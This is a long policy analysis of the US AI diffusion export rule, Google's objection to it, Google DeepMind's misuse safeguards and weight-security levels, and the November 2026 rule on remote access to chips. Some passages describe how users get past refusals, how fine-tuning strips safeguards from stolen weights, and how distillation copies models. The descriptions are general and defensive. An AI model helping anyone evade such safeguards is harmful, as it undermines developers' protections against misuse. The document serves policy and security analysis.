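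American companies could also have lost business without losing chip sales. Goujon and colleagues argue that China's open-weight models appeal to countries with little computing power because they cost less to run and work on hardware the user controls. A capped country might have run Chinese models on its limited stock of Nvidia chips. This would hardly have affected Nvidia, but Google, which sells access to its own models through its cloud, might have lost business.

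### What would settle the dispute

The diffusion rule never applied in practice, so no fall in smuggling or loss of American sales can be attributed to it. The growth of smuggling in 2025 does not prove that the caps would have prevented it. Epoch AI attributes part of that growth to the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20, which cut off a legal supply and gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to use the black market. Huawei exported few chips in 2025, but this is weak evidence of what Tier 2 countries would have done under caps, because most of them could still buy from Nvidia.

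Even trade figures from early 2025 don't show what would have happened without the rule, because buyers already knew about it. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Tom's Hardware linked the surge to purchases made before the rule took effect. Some of those chips might have arrived later, or not at all, if BIS had never published the rule.

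The most useful evidence on smuggling would be a record that lists each order under the buyer's ultimate parent company and is matched against the chips inspectors later find in that company's data centres. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites was a rough version of this. If most missing chips came from orders above 1,700 H100s, the caps would have applied to the main smuggling route. If most came from many small buyers, Anthropic was right to ask for a lower limit, and the caps would have achieved little without one. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. Those disclosures may provide some of this information.

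Cloud providers could answer the main question about renting by reporting how much computing power they supply to companies with Chinese parents, and in which countries. If Google's own figure was low, publishing it in 2025 could have strengthened its case.

To test the fear of losing customers to Huawei, researchers would need data on Huawei's deliveries and prices outside China, and a record of what buyers did after BIS refused or delayed a licence. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil might produce such refusals and delays. But it exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, so researchers will learn more from it about how local buyers respond than about Google's main complaint, the burden on American cloud providers.

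## Google DeepMind on misuse and stolen weights, and what the rule offered

The diffusion rule controlled the weights of AI models as well as chips, but Google did not mention the weight control when it objected to the rule in March 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has written at length about stolen weights and other routes to misuse, including in a safety framework it updated in February 2025 and a technical paper it published that April. These documents let readers check how much the rule would have reduced the dangers that worried DeepMind, and whether Google's objection was consistent with what DeepMind was saying.

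### What DeepMind means by misuse

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could prevent AI from causing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that at least matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030.

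Google DeepMind defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. For example, a hacker might get a model to help attack a power grid. The other three risk areas are misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

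DeepMind's definition of misuse requires a conflict between user and developer. It covers a terrorist who gets past a chatbot's refusals and a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model, but not a government that trains its own model to design weapons, because that government is both developer and user. BIS wrote the diffusion rule largely with such governments in mind, so the definition covers only part of the danger the rule addressed.

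### The defences in the 2025 paper

Before adding any defences, the developer tests whether the model can do anything dangerous enough to need them. It would be unethical to let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with the model's help, so evaluators use substitute tasks, such as an exam on the relevant knowledge. If the model does badly even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm. If it does well, the developer needs defences and a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the defences are good enough.

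The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, but Shah and colleagues do not expect this to be enough. They point out that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image-recognition models resist deliberate deception, and that anyone with full access to such a model can still fool it easily. They therefore add limits on who can use a dangerous capability, and monitoring by automated classifiers and human reviewers, who look for users trying to reach it.

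Google DeepMind bases these limits on banking rules. A bank has to identify its customers, check them against lists of known terrorists and, in risky cases, find out who really owns a company. A developer could do the same before giving anyone a model with dangerous capabilities, and could also ask what they want it for. It could then watch for sudden jumps in use, a change in who owns the account, or connections from sanctioned countries. Google DeepMind notes that bank customers used to split up transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold, until the law made splitting an offence. Chip buyers could have used the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders in a similar way.

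The developer also has to decide what everyone else gets. It could offer the public a version without the dangerous capability and keep the full version for approved users, or it could give everyone the same model and check a user's permission only when they try to use that capability.

None of this works against someone who has the weights, because they can easily remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). Shah and colleagues want developers to give access to the weights only to staff who need it, and only for as long as they do. Other software should reach the model through a narrow interface that the developer can harden and monitor for signs of theft. They also favour confidential computing, which should protect the weights even from an attacker who has broken into the server, though it is easier to use for running a finished model than for training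 one.

A developer could adopt all these measures without waiting for a government. But the authors call technical solutions only half of the picture. They also want effective governance, especially agreement on standards, so that competition does not push developers into a race to the bottom on safety. Their chapter on misuse does not discuss export controls.

### How capability levels trigger security measures

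Google DeepMind applies this approach to Google's models through its Frontier Safety Framework. It lists four editions, the latest being version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The framework is organized around Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. For each level, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends how well the developer should protect the model's weights.

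| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | 2+ |
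| AI research acceleration 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The numbers come from RAND, an American research organization, which grades security by the attackers it should withstand. RAND's level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and its level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. DeepMind added level 2+, which extends RAND's level 2 to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks, an insider-threat team and round-the-clock incident response. Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from reaching the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data centre around them.

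DeepMind tests each model for signs that it is approaching a critical level and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below it. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google must either give the weights the recommended security or decide that their existing security is adequate. This applies even to further development, because weights can be stolen before a model is released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its newest frontier model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, so Argon probably did not trigger the recommendation of level 3 security.

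For the three misuse levels, DeepMind does not recommend security strong enough to stop the hackers of a major state. It accepts that such hackers might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to reduce the harm if they stole one, and concludes that higher security is probably not worth slowing innovation for. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. Here it gives little weight to the possibility that a capable thief could steal the model and sell or publish it. DeepMind adds that its actual security may often exceed the minimums it recommends.

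Google can also settle for its existing security if that matches what other developers give similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review by frontierrisk, considers the new edition an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The review also calls the new section on governance thin. That section is three sentences long and does not name the people or committee who decide.

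### Why DeepMind wants other developers to act

DeepMind writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". If ten developers have models with the same dangerous capability and nine protect their weights well, a thief can still target the tenth. The nine would have protected their own intellectual property but done much less for everyone else.

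Only some AI developers have adopted voluntary safety policies so far. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models.

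DeepMind's stated standard for protecting weights from misuse was lower in March 2025, when Google objected to the diffusion rule, than it is now. Version 2.0 of the framework, in force at the time, was the first to recommend security levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would show where the strongest efforts against theft were needed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, which defined the critical levels more sharply and gave more detail on how the company assesses risk. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the three misuse levels to 2+ and introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

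### What Google told the government in 2024

A year before it objected to the diffusion rule, Google advised another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked for comments on powerful open-weight models. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), dated 27 March, argued that the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed their risks. But Google also expected some future models to have capabilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, that would justify a presumption against publishing their weights.

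Google argued that releasing open weights calls for more care than offering a model through an interface, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, users can fine-tune them for harmful purposes whatever the licence says, and the developer cannot centrally fix a flaw it discovers later. Google suggested that developers might first offer their most capable models through a controlled interface for an extended period, and publish the weights only if there were no major safety incidents. It also urged developers to protect weights from theft throughout development, because a thief could publish them regardless of what the developer decides about release.

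Google wanted the government to help decide which capabilities were too dangerous, particularly those related to CBRN weapons. Once officials and developers had identified the risks, they could set capability thresholds that would trigger more testing or stronger cybersecurity. In a footnote, however, Google advised the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting the release of models before anyone had defined the dangers more precisely. It warned in particular against relying on limited factors "such as compute power rather than capabilities".

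BIS, also part of the Commerce Department, issued the diffusion rule less than ten months later. It based the control on model weights on computing power, the measure Google had cautioned against. But it exempted published weights, so the rule did not restrict the open releases Google had wanted to protect.

### Four routes to misuse

The rule and DeepMind's measures overlap on only some of the ways in which a dangerous actor could obtain a capable model.

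| Route | What the diffusion rule would have done | What DeepMind's measures do |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights of a closed model | Set security standards for weights stored abroad | Protect Google's weights wherever it keeps them |
| Renting chips to train a model | Required BIS's consent for some of the largest training runs | Nothing directly |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Left published weights alone | Govern only Google's own releases |
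| Abusing or copying a model through its interface | Left most ordinary access alone | Refuse, monitor, vet and ban |

Because thieves don't apply for export licences, the rule's control on model weights would have worked against theft mainly through its security standards for weights stored abroad. Some of those standards closely resemble DeepMind's advice, especially the limit on how fast each interface could send out data.

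If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a connection sending 63 kilobytes a second, less than most video calls use, would transmit them all in six months. That was the rule's threshold for restricting an interface's functions. Almost any interface serving many customers would send data faster than that, so its operator would have ended up with something close to the narrow interface that Shah and colleagues recommend.

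For weights stored abroad, the rule was in some ways stricter than level 2+, DeepMind's recommended minimum. It required screening staff for past work for embargoed governments, whereas level 2+ focuses on insiders and non-state attackers. But a US developer that kept its weights in the US was not exporting them, and the weight control set no security standard for the building that held them. DeepMind's framework covers Google's weights both in the US and abroad, although nobody outside Google can enforce it.

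The chip caps would have done little to stop a thief from using a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a terabyte of weights with some memory left over. A buyer using the whole exemption for small orders, about 1,700 H100s a year, could have run roughly 100 copies of such a model at once. A country short of chips might have struggled to offer the stolen model to millions of people, but it could still have run it for a weapons programme.

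DeepMind's framework applies to Google's own models. A customer who rents Google's chips to train a different model is that model's developer and can leave out every safeguard. DeepMind's measures do little about this danger, but the diffusion rule addressed it by restricting who could train the largest models on a validated provider's chips.

The rule would have left much of this route open because it did not prevent smaller training runs. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, its 25 percent allowance for fine-tuning is about 725,000 H100 chip-days at the speed assumed earlier, far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards. Someone who had downloaded or stolen a model could therefore have altered it on rented chips without coming near the limit, though a validated provider still had to prevent certain military and intelligence uses.

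Shah and colleagues propose checks borrowed from banking, but only for people seeking access to a model with dangerous capabilities. Google could extend these checks to customers who rent large clusters. It would need to know much the same things about them, such as who ultimately owns the customer and what they want the capacity for.

**Downloading open weights.** Neither approach could do much about a model that another company had already published, such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepMind can only decide what Google publishes, but it recommends using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by finding and repairing flaws in critical software. These defences would help whichever model an attacker used.

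Other companies' open releases would also have weakened both the rule's protections and Google DeepMind's own. The rule's effective threshold for closed models would have risen as open-weight models improved. Under Google DeepMind's framework, Google may accept weaker safeguards if a similarly capable public model has few. Both approaches sensibly assume that there is little point in guarding what anyone can download, but they also allow one careless developer to lower the standard for everyone else.

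DeepMind's most detailed defences are against misuse through a model's interface, a route the rule left largely open. In April 2025, Google told the OECD that it releases models gradually, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users (Google, 2025).

Google applied the idea to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google gave the model first to vetted cyber defenders and planned to release it to developers and consumers later. It also planned to give those defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Google could not rule out, in its summary of its safety tests, that the model had reached various thresholds. For the version without cyber guardrails, Google depends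 heavily on having vetted the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

A user can also try to copy a model by training another one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Shah and colleagues think this may work, although the original model's refusals might keep the most dangerous capabilities out of the copy. If the threat proves realistic, they want developers to detect such attempts and limit how much an account can extract. The diffusion rule's limit on outgoing data would not have helped much, because the copier needs the model's answers rather than its weights. The copy would also be a new model, so the rule's control on weights would not have covered it if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

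### Should weights need an export licence?

Supporters of licensing weights argue, as Anthropic and the think tank IAPS did, that stolen weights would undermine the chip controls. A legal requirement would also keep careless developers from undercutting careful ones, which voluntary policies cannot do.

Critics can answer that theft is already illegal and that the licence requirement would mostly fall on honest recipients. BIS would by default have refused a licence to send an Indian bank or hospital a copy of a leading closed model for its own data centre, however good its security. BIS replied that thieves can steal from honest recipients too. That is true, but it is a reason to test the recipient's security, and the rule did not let a company headquartered in Tier 2 qualify for the exemption by meeting the security standards.

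The choice of threshold is harder to settle. In its 2024 comment, Google argued that a small specialized model could be more dangerous in its field than a large general one. It also cited research on improvements that developers can make after training, such as giving a model better tools. Most of these improvements raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. With such an improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, one-fifth of BIS's threshold, might therefore perform as well as an unimproved model at the threshold.

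Supporters of a computing threshold can cite DeepMind's own researchers on how hard it is to measure capabilities directly. Shah and colleagues write that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, that evaluators often cannot test a whole dangerous task, and that nobody can run the tests constantly. Before sending the weights, an exporter needs to know whether the law applies. It can count the operations used in training, but two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon. A regulator could use computation to decide which models to test and capability to decide which ones to control. Google allowed for something like this in 2024, when it wrote that narrow assessments based on computation might supplement capability thresholds for the most advanced models.

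The law firm Gibson Dunn warned that enforcement abroad would also be a problem, and weights are much easier to move unnoticed than servers. The weight control's security standards, which a US company could follow and an assessor could inspect, are therefore easier to justify than its attempt to govern models that foreigners train in their own countries.

### Does Google's objection fit with DeepMind's concern?

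Google's objection to the diffusion rule may conflict with DeepMind's position on security. In April 2025, DeepMind's researchers called for common standards so that competition would not erode safety, and the laboratory now says that its security recommendations need to be adopted across the whole field. Governments can compel developers who will not adopt such measures voluntarily. The diffusion rule would have compelled some of them, and its storage standards were partly stricter than DeepMind's own. Yet Google told the administration that the rule imposed disproportionate burdens.

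The rule would not have given DeepMind the protection it wanted across the field. It let US developers choose their own security for weights they kept in the United States, and in practice it had little control over Chinese developers. Much of the rule's complexity came from limits on where companies could put chips, and DeepMind does not include limits on chips among its proposed defences against misuse. Someone can support strong security for model weights and also think that Google should be free to place more than 7 percent of its chips in India.

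Google did not say which of the rule's burdens it meant. If it meant the caps and the limits on location, its objection does not conflict with anything DeepMind wrote about theft. An objection to the security standards for data centres would be harder to reconcile with what DeepMind wrote, because DeepMind recommends similar measures. Google could still have argued that the standards were too broad, since they also covered data centres that held no weights.

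The more favourable reading is that Google wanted to prevent misuse and theft through company security and narrower controls. It asked for export controls that target "the most pertinent risks" and for security protocols agreed with other countries. DeepMind also weighs security against its drawbacks, and has declined to recommend higher levels for its own misuse thresholds for that reason, so Google can consistently apply the same test to a regulation. This reading is convincing for theft and for abuse through an interface, where DeepMind has described what it would do instead. It is much weaker for rented computing power, because Google proposed no specific control that would stop a hostile customer from training a dangerous model.

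The record does not establish what Google thought of the rule's control on model weights. Google's 2024 comment suggests that it might have welcomed the storage standards and disliked the threshold of 10^26 operations, but Google wrote that comment before the rule existed, and it was about publishing weights rather than exporting them.

Google's objection therefore seems compatible with DeepMind's concern, from what the two have published. But the objection leaves a practical problem unsolved. DeepMind says its protections lose much of their value if other developers do not adopt them, and in March 2025 Google did not tell the government what, if anything, should require those developers to do so.

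## What the November 2026 replacement kept and dropped

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. The rescission came in another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also lifted the limits on where American cloud providers could put their chips. That probably removed most of what Google had objected to. The new rule also restricted renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, a practice the diffusion rule had mostly left alone and Anthropic had wanted to curb.

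Policy changed several times before the November 2026 replacement. When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it issued three guidance documents, covering chips used to train AI models, ways for industry to prevent diversion, and China's own advanced chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for H200-class chips going to China. The Federal Register notice (2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. It also required an outside laboratory to check every shipment, and required the recipient to prevent unauthorized remote access. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft worldwide licensing scheme, and in July it eased controls for the United Arab Emirates.

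Meanwhile, the diffusion rule was still formally in force. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about whether to comply. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the rescission was a "rule". Agencies have to submit rules to Congress, so the answer could have affected whether BIS had properly set the diffusion rule aside. The formal rescission makes this question much less important in practice.

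### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, along with the tiers and country caps that depended on it. It also ended both kinds of validated status for data centres, NVEU and UVEU. An American cloud provider therefore no longer has to keep half of its computing power in the United States or stay below 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. The National Law Review reports that the exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and small orders have ended too.

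BIS also removed the control on model weights and its claim to jurisdiction over models that foreigners train on controlled chips. An American developer no longer needs a licence under that control to give an Indian company a copy of its best closed-weight model. The security standards for weights stored abroad, which resembled Google DeepMind's advice on preventing theft, lapsed with the licence requirement.

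According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement keeps two parts of the old framework, the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS also restored the earlier, narrower list of destinations for which exports need a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 such countries before the new additions.

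In July 2025 Warren, a Democrat, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep the incentive to build data centres in the United States. BIS gave up the most direct incentive of this kind when it removed the location shares. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), President Trump has commented on possibly restricting the data centres that US companies operate abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy.

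### The licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies

Under the main new control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100s. The companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS therefore dropped the three tiers but kept a list much like Tier 3 and applied it to the data centre's customers.

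TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much computing power a customer can use at once. As worded, the control seems to cover a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week but not one that rents 700 for a year.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the diffusion rule allowed small orders of more than twice that amount without a licence. But the two amounts are not directly comparable, because the old limit applied to what an ordinary Tier 2 buyer could purchase in a year, and Chinese companies could not use that allowance at all.

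The new control is better compared with the diffusion rule's treatment of rented chips. The diffusion rule mainly restricted renting chips to train models above 10^26 operations, and it let providers rent out chips to run finished models. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but the same chips could run more than 40 copies of a model with a terabyte of weights. The new control covers both training and running models, so it affects many customers that the diffusion rule would not have affected.

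The rule is less clear about how a data centre should count several Chinese customers. If ten unrelated companies each rent 100 H100s there, they have access to about 15,800,000 TPP in total, which is over the threshold, but each has far less. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. But WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting all the restricted companies' access at the data centre together. The difference could determine whether a cloud provider with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

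Providers cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. But on ChinaTalk's median estimate, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, and replacing all of that capacity this way would take more than 1,300 data centres. Chips spread across unconnected providers would also be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to work together.

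BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems". These are tools used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on a social media site. The data centre can provide computing power only for that purpose, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Chinese social media and shopping companies could benefit, but the provider would have to know that the customer was not also using the chips to train a chatbot.

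The control is a licence requirement rather than a ban. BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to buy H200s for use in China, or its provider might get a licence to rent similar chips to it in Malaysia. BIS's decisions will determine how much Chinese companies lose.

### Customer checks and the 90-day period

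Before shipping chips, a supplier has to find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a strong reason to refuse data centres that do not answer.

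The checks have to extend beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the restriction also applies if a permitted customer, say a Singaporean start-up, uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. Few cloud providers would learn this from a customer's address and payment details. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not give providers the right to ask for the information they need.

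The duties continue after delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that the recipient will need one if it later gives restricted companies access above the threshold.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough, and those without a licence may "face future export restrictions", in BIS's words. BIS has not said what happens to a data centre that applied promptly but is still waiting. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

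### BIS's authority over rented chips

BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. The diffusion rule worked around this by attaching conditions to the owner's permission to have the chips, while the new rule makes a broader claim.

For a new shipment, BIS regulates the export of the chips and considers what the data centre will do with them, much as its other controls consider how buyers use American goods. For chips already installed, BIS says that changing from a permitted use to a prohibited one is itself a "transfer (in-country)". On this view, a provider in Frankfurt that signs up a large Chinese customer needs permission for a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company.

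WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorizes every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Congress has not passed the bill. A court might accept the control on new shipments but reject BIS's definition of a transfer, which would weaken the rule for chips already abroad.

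BIS also claims that part of the restriction was already in force under a 2023 rule. That rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed place. BIS says the requirement has always applied when such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

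Many companies had understood the law differently. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats the claim as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". The claim is most serious for clusters built for a single Chinese customer. In a general cloud data centre with thousands of customers, one customer would rarely use more than half of the centre.

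Government agencies may have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of such disagreement.

### Licences for six countries and the exception for US companies

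The second new control requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will review each application individually, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, and BIS can add countries to the list.

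Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where AI chip imports had grown out of proportion to local economies. The choice also fits the known smuggling cases, the largest of which involve Malaysia and Singapore. India is not on the list, although C4ADS traced some smaller shipments through it.

Under BIS's rule, a supplier does not need the licence for the five countries if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. Google's subsidiary in Singapore would qualify because its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is American, but a Singaporean cloud company would not.

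The company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips must file monthly reports. Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A server maker shipping to Google's data centre in Singapore would report that shipment, while Google would report any of its own TPUs that it sends there.

The National Law Review describes the exception as applying when either the ultimate consignee or the end user is a US company. This might help Google where it runs chips in a local partner's building, but a "sovereign" cloud that a local company owns and Google only helps operate would be harder to classify.

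The exception covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. WilmerHale points out that the control on serving Chinese companies has no exception for data centres run by US companies. If Google gave a Chinese customer access to 1,000 H100s in Singapore, it would not need the country licence, because Google is headquartered in the US, but it would still need a licence to serve that customer.

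Under separate rules for the United Arab Emirates, most shipments there need a licence, but BIS will review applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a list of approved companies. Having an American parent company is therefore not enough to avoid the licence requirement in the UAE, unlike in Malaysia. Approval under these terms doesn't override the control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

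### Comparison with the 2025 requests

The table compares the new rule with what the two companies told the government in March and April 2025.

| Subject | November 2026 rule | Google in 2025 | Anthropic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers and caps | Removed | Objected to the burden on US cloud providers, without naming the caps | Keep them |
| Share of computing power kept in the US | Requirement removed | No specific request | Supported the rule's location requirements |
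| Small orders | Licence for any quantity in the five countries, except for US companies | No specific request | Lower the limit on orders without a licence |
| High-risk countries | Licences decided case by case | Target "the most pertinent risks" | Require agreements between governments before they host large data centres |
| US companies abroad | Exempt from the licence in the five countries, with monthly reports | Avoid "undue competitive disadvantages" and simplify licensing | No specific request |
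| Chinese companies renting chips | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP | No specific request | Act against remote access through those agreements |
| Model weights | Control removed | Not mentioned | Restrict exports of certain weights |
| Other governments | Possible trade penalties for tolerating evasion | "Robust international engagement" | Set conditions on smuggling and export controls |

The replacement dropped the caps and the weight control, two of Anthropic's main requests. On small orders, BIS went further than Anthropic had asked, but only for a few countries. A Malaysian company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the diffusion rule and now needs one for its first chip. But an Indian company can apparently buy any number without a licence, unless a Chinese company owns it or will use the chips. If smugglers move from Malaysia to a country that is not on the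 list, BIS will have to notice and add that country.

Anthropic had proposed letting countries earn more chips by improving their controls. In the new rule, BIS instead warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The rule does let BIS consider a country's cooperation when deciding licences, so good behaviour could still help.

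The replacement rule is closer than the 2025 rule to Google's general preference for targeted controls that leave American companies free to compete. This does not show that Google influenced it, because TechNet, Microsoft, Nvidia and foreign governments had also objected to the caps. Google also had not publicly asked for an exception based on a company's headquarters, or for a control on Chinese cloud customers. Anthropic had raised the issue of remote access, but so had BIS and members of Congress.

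### What cloud providers gained and what they must now do

The US provider in the earlier example had one million H100-equivalents, with 90,000 in its largest Tier 2 market, and would have exceeded the 7 percent limit by 20,000. After the rescission, it can keep all 90,000 there and add more without first building in the United States. It also avoids the audits, building standards and notice periods that came with UVEU status.

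The replacement's effect on Google varies among the twelve Tier 2 countries where Google Cloud had regions in early 2025. In Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, Google can use the exception for US companies. In Qatar and Saudi Arabia, it still faces the older licence requirement for the Gulf states. Chip exports to the other seven, including India and Poland, appear to need no licence based on the destination alone.

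American providers also have a clear advantage over their rivals in the five newly listed countries. A Brazilian cloud company has to apply for a licence for its chips, while Google's shipments only have to be reported. Google complained in 2025 that the diffusion rule burdened US providers disproportionately. The replacement puts a heavier burden on local companies, and on Japanese and European ones that want to build in the same countries.

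The control on Chinese customers applies to both American and foreign providers. Google will have to give chip suppliers information about its customers before the suppliers can ship to its foreign data centres. For its TPUs, Google is both the exporter and the operator, so it already holds the customer records that determine whether it needs a licence. It will also need to notice when a permitted customer comes under Chinese control or starts training a model for a Chinese company.

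Some of these checks resemble those UVEU status would have required, but they now apply more widely. A German provider buying chips for use in Germany faced few restrictions under the diffusion rule, but it now has to answer the same questions about its customers as a provider in Malaysia. Large companies such as Google already employ compliance staff who can do this work, while a small provider may find it simpler to turn away customers with any Chinese connection.

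There is no public figure for how much Chinese business Google could lose. Cloud providers might be able to keep some Chinese customers by serving them from the United States, because the rule covers exports to foreign data centres and does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in the United States.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Google and Anthropic can file comments under docket BIS-2026-0628 until 19 January 2027, but providers have to comply in the meantime.
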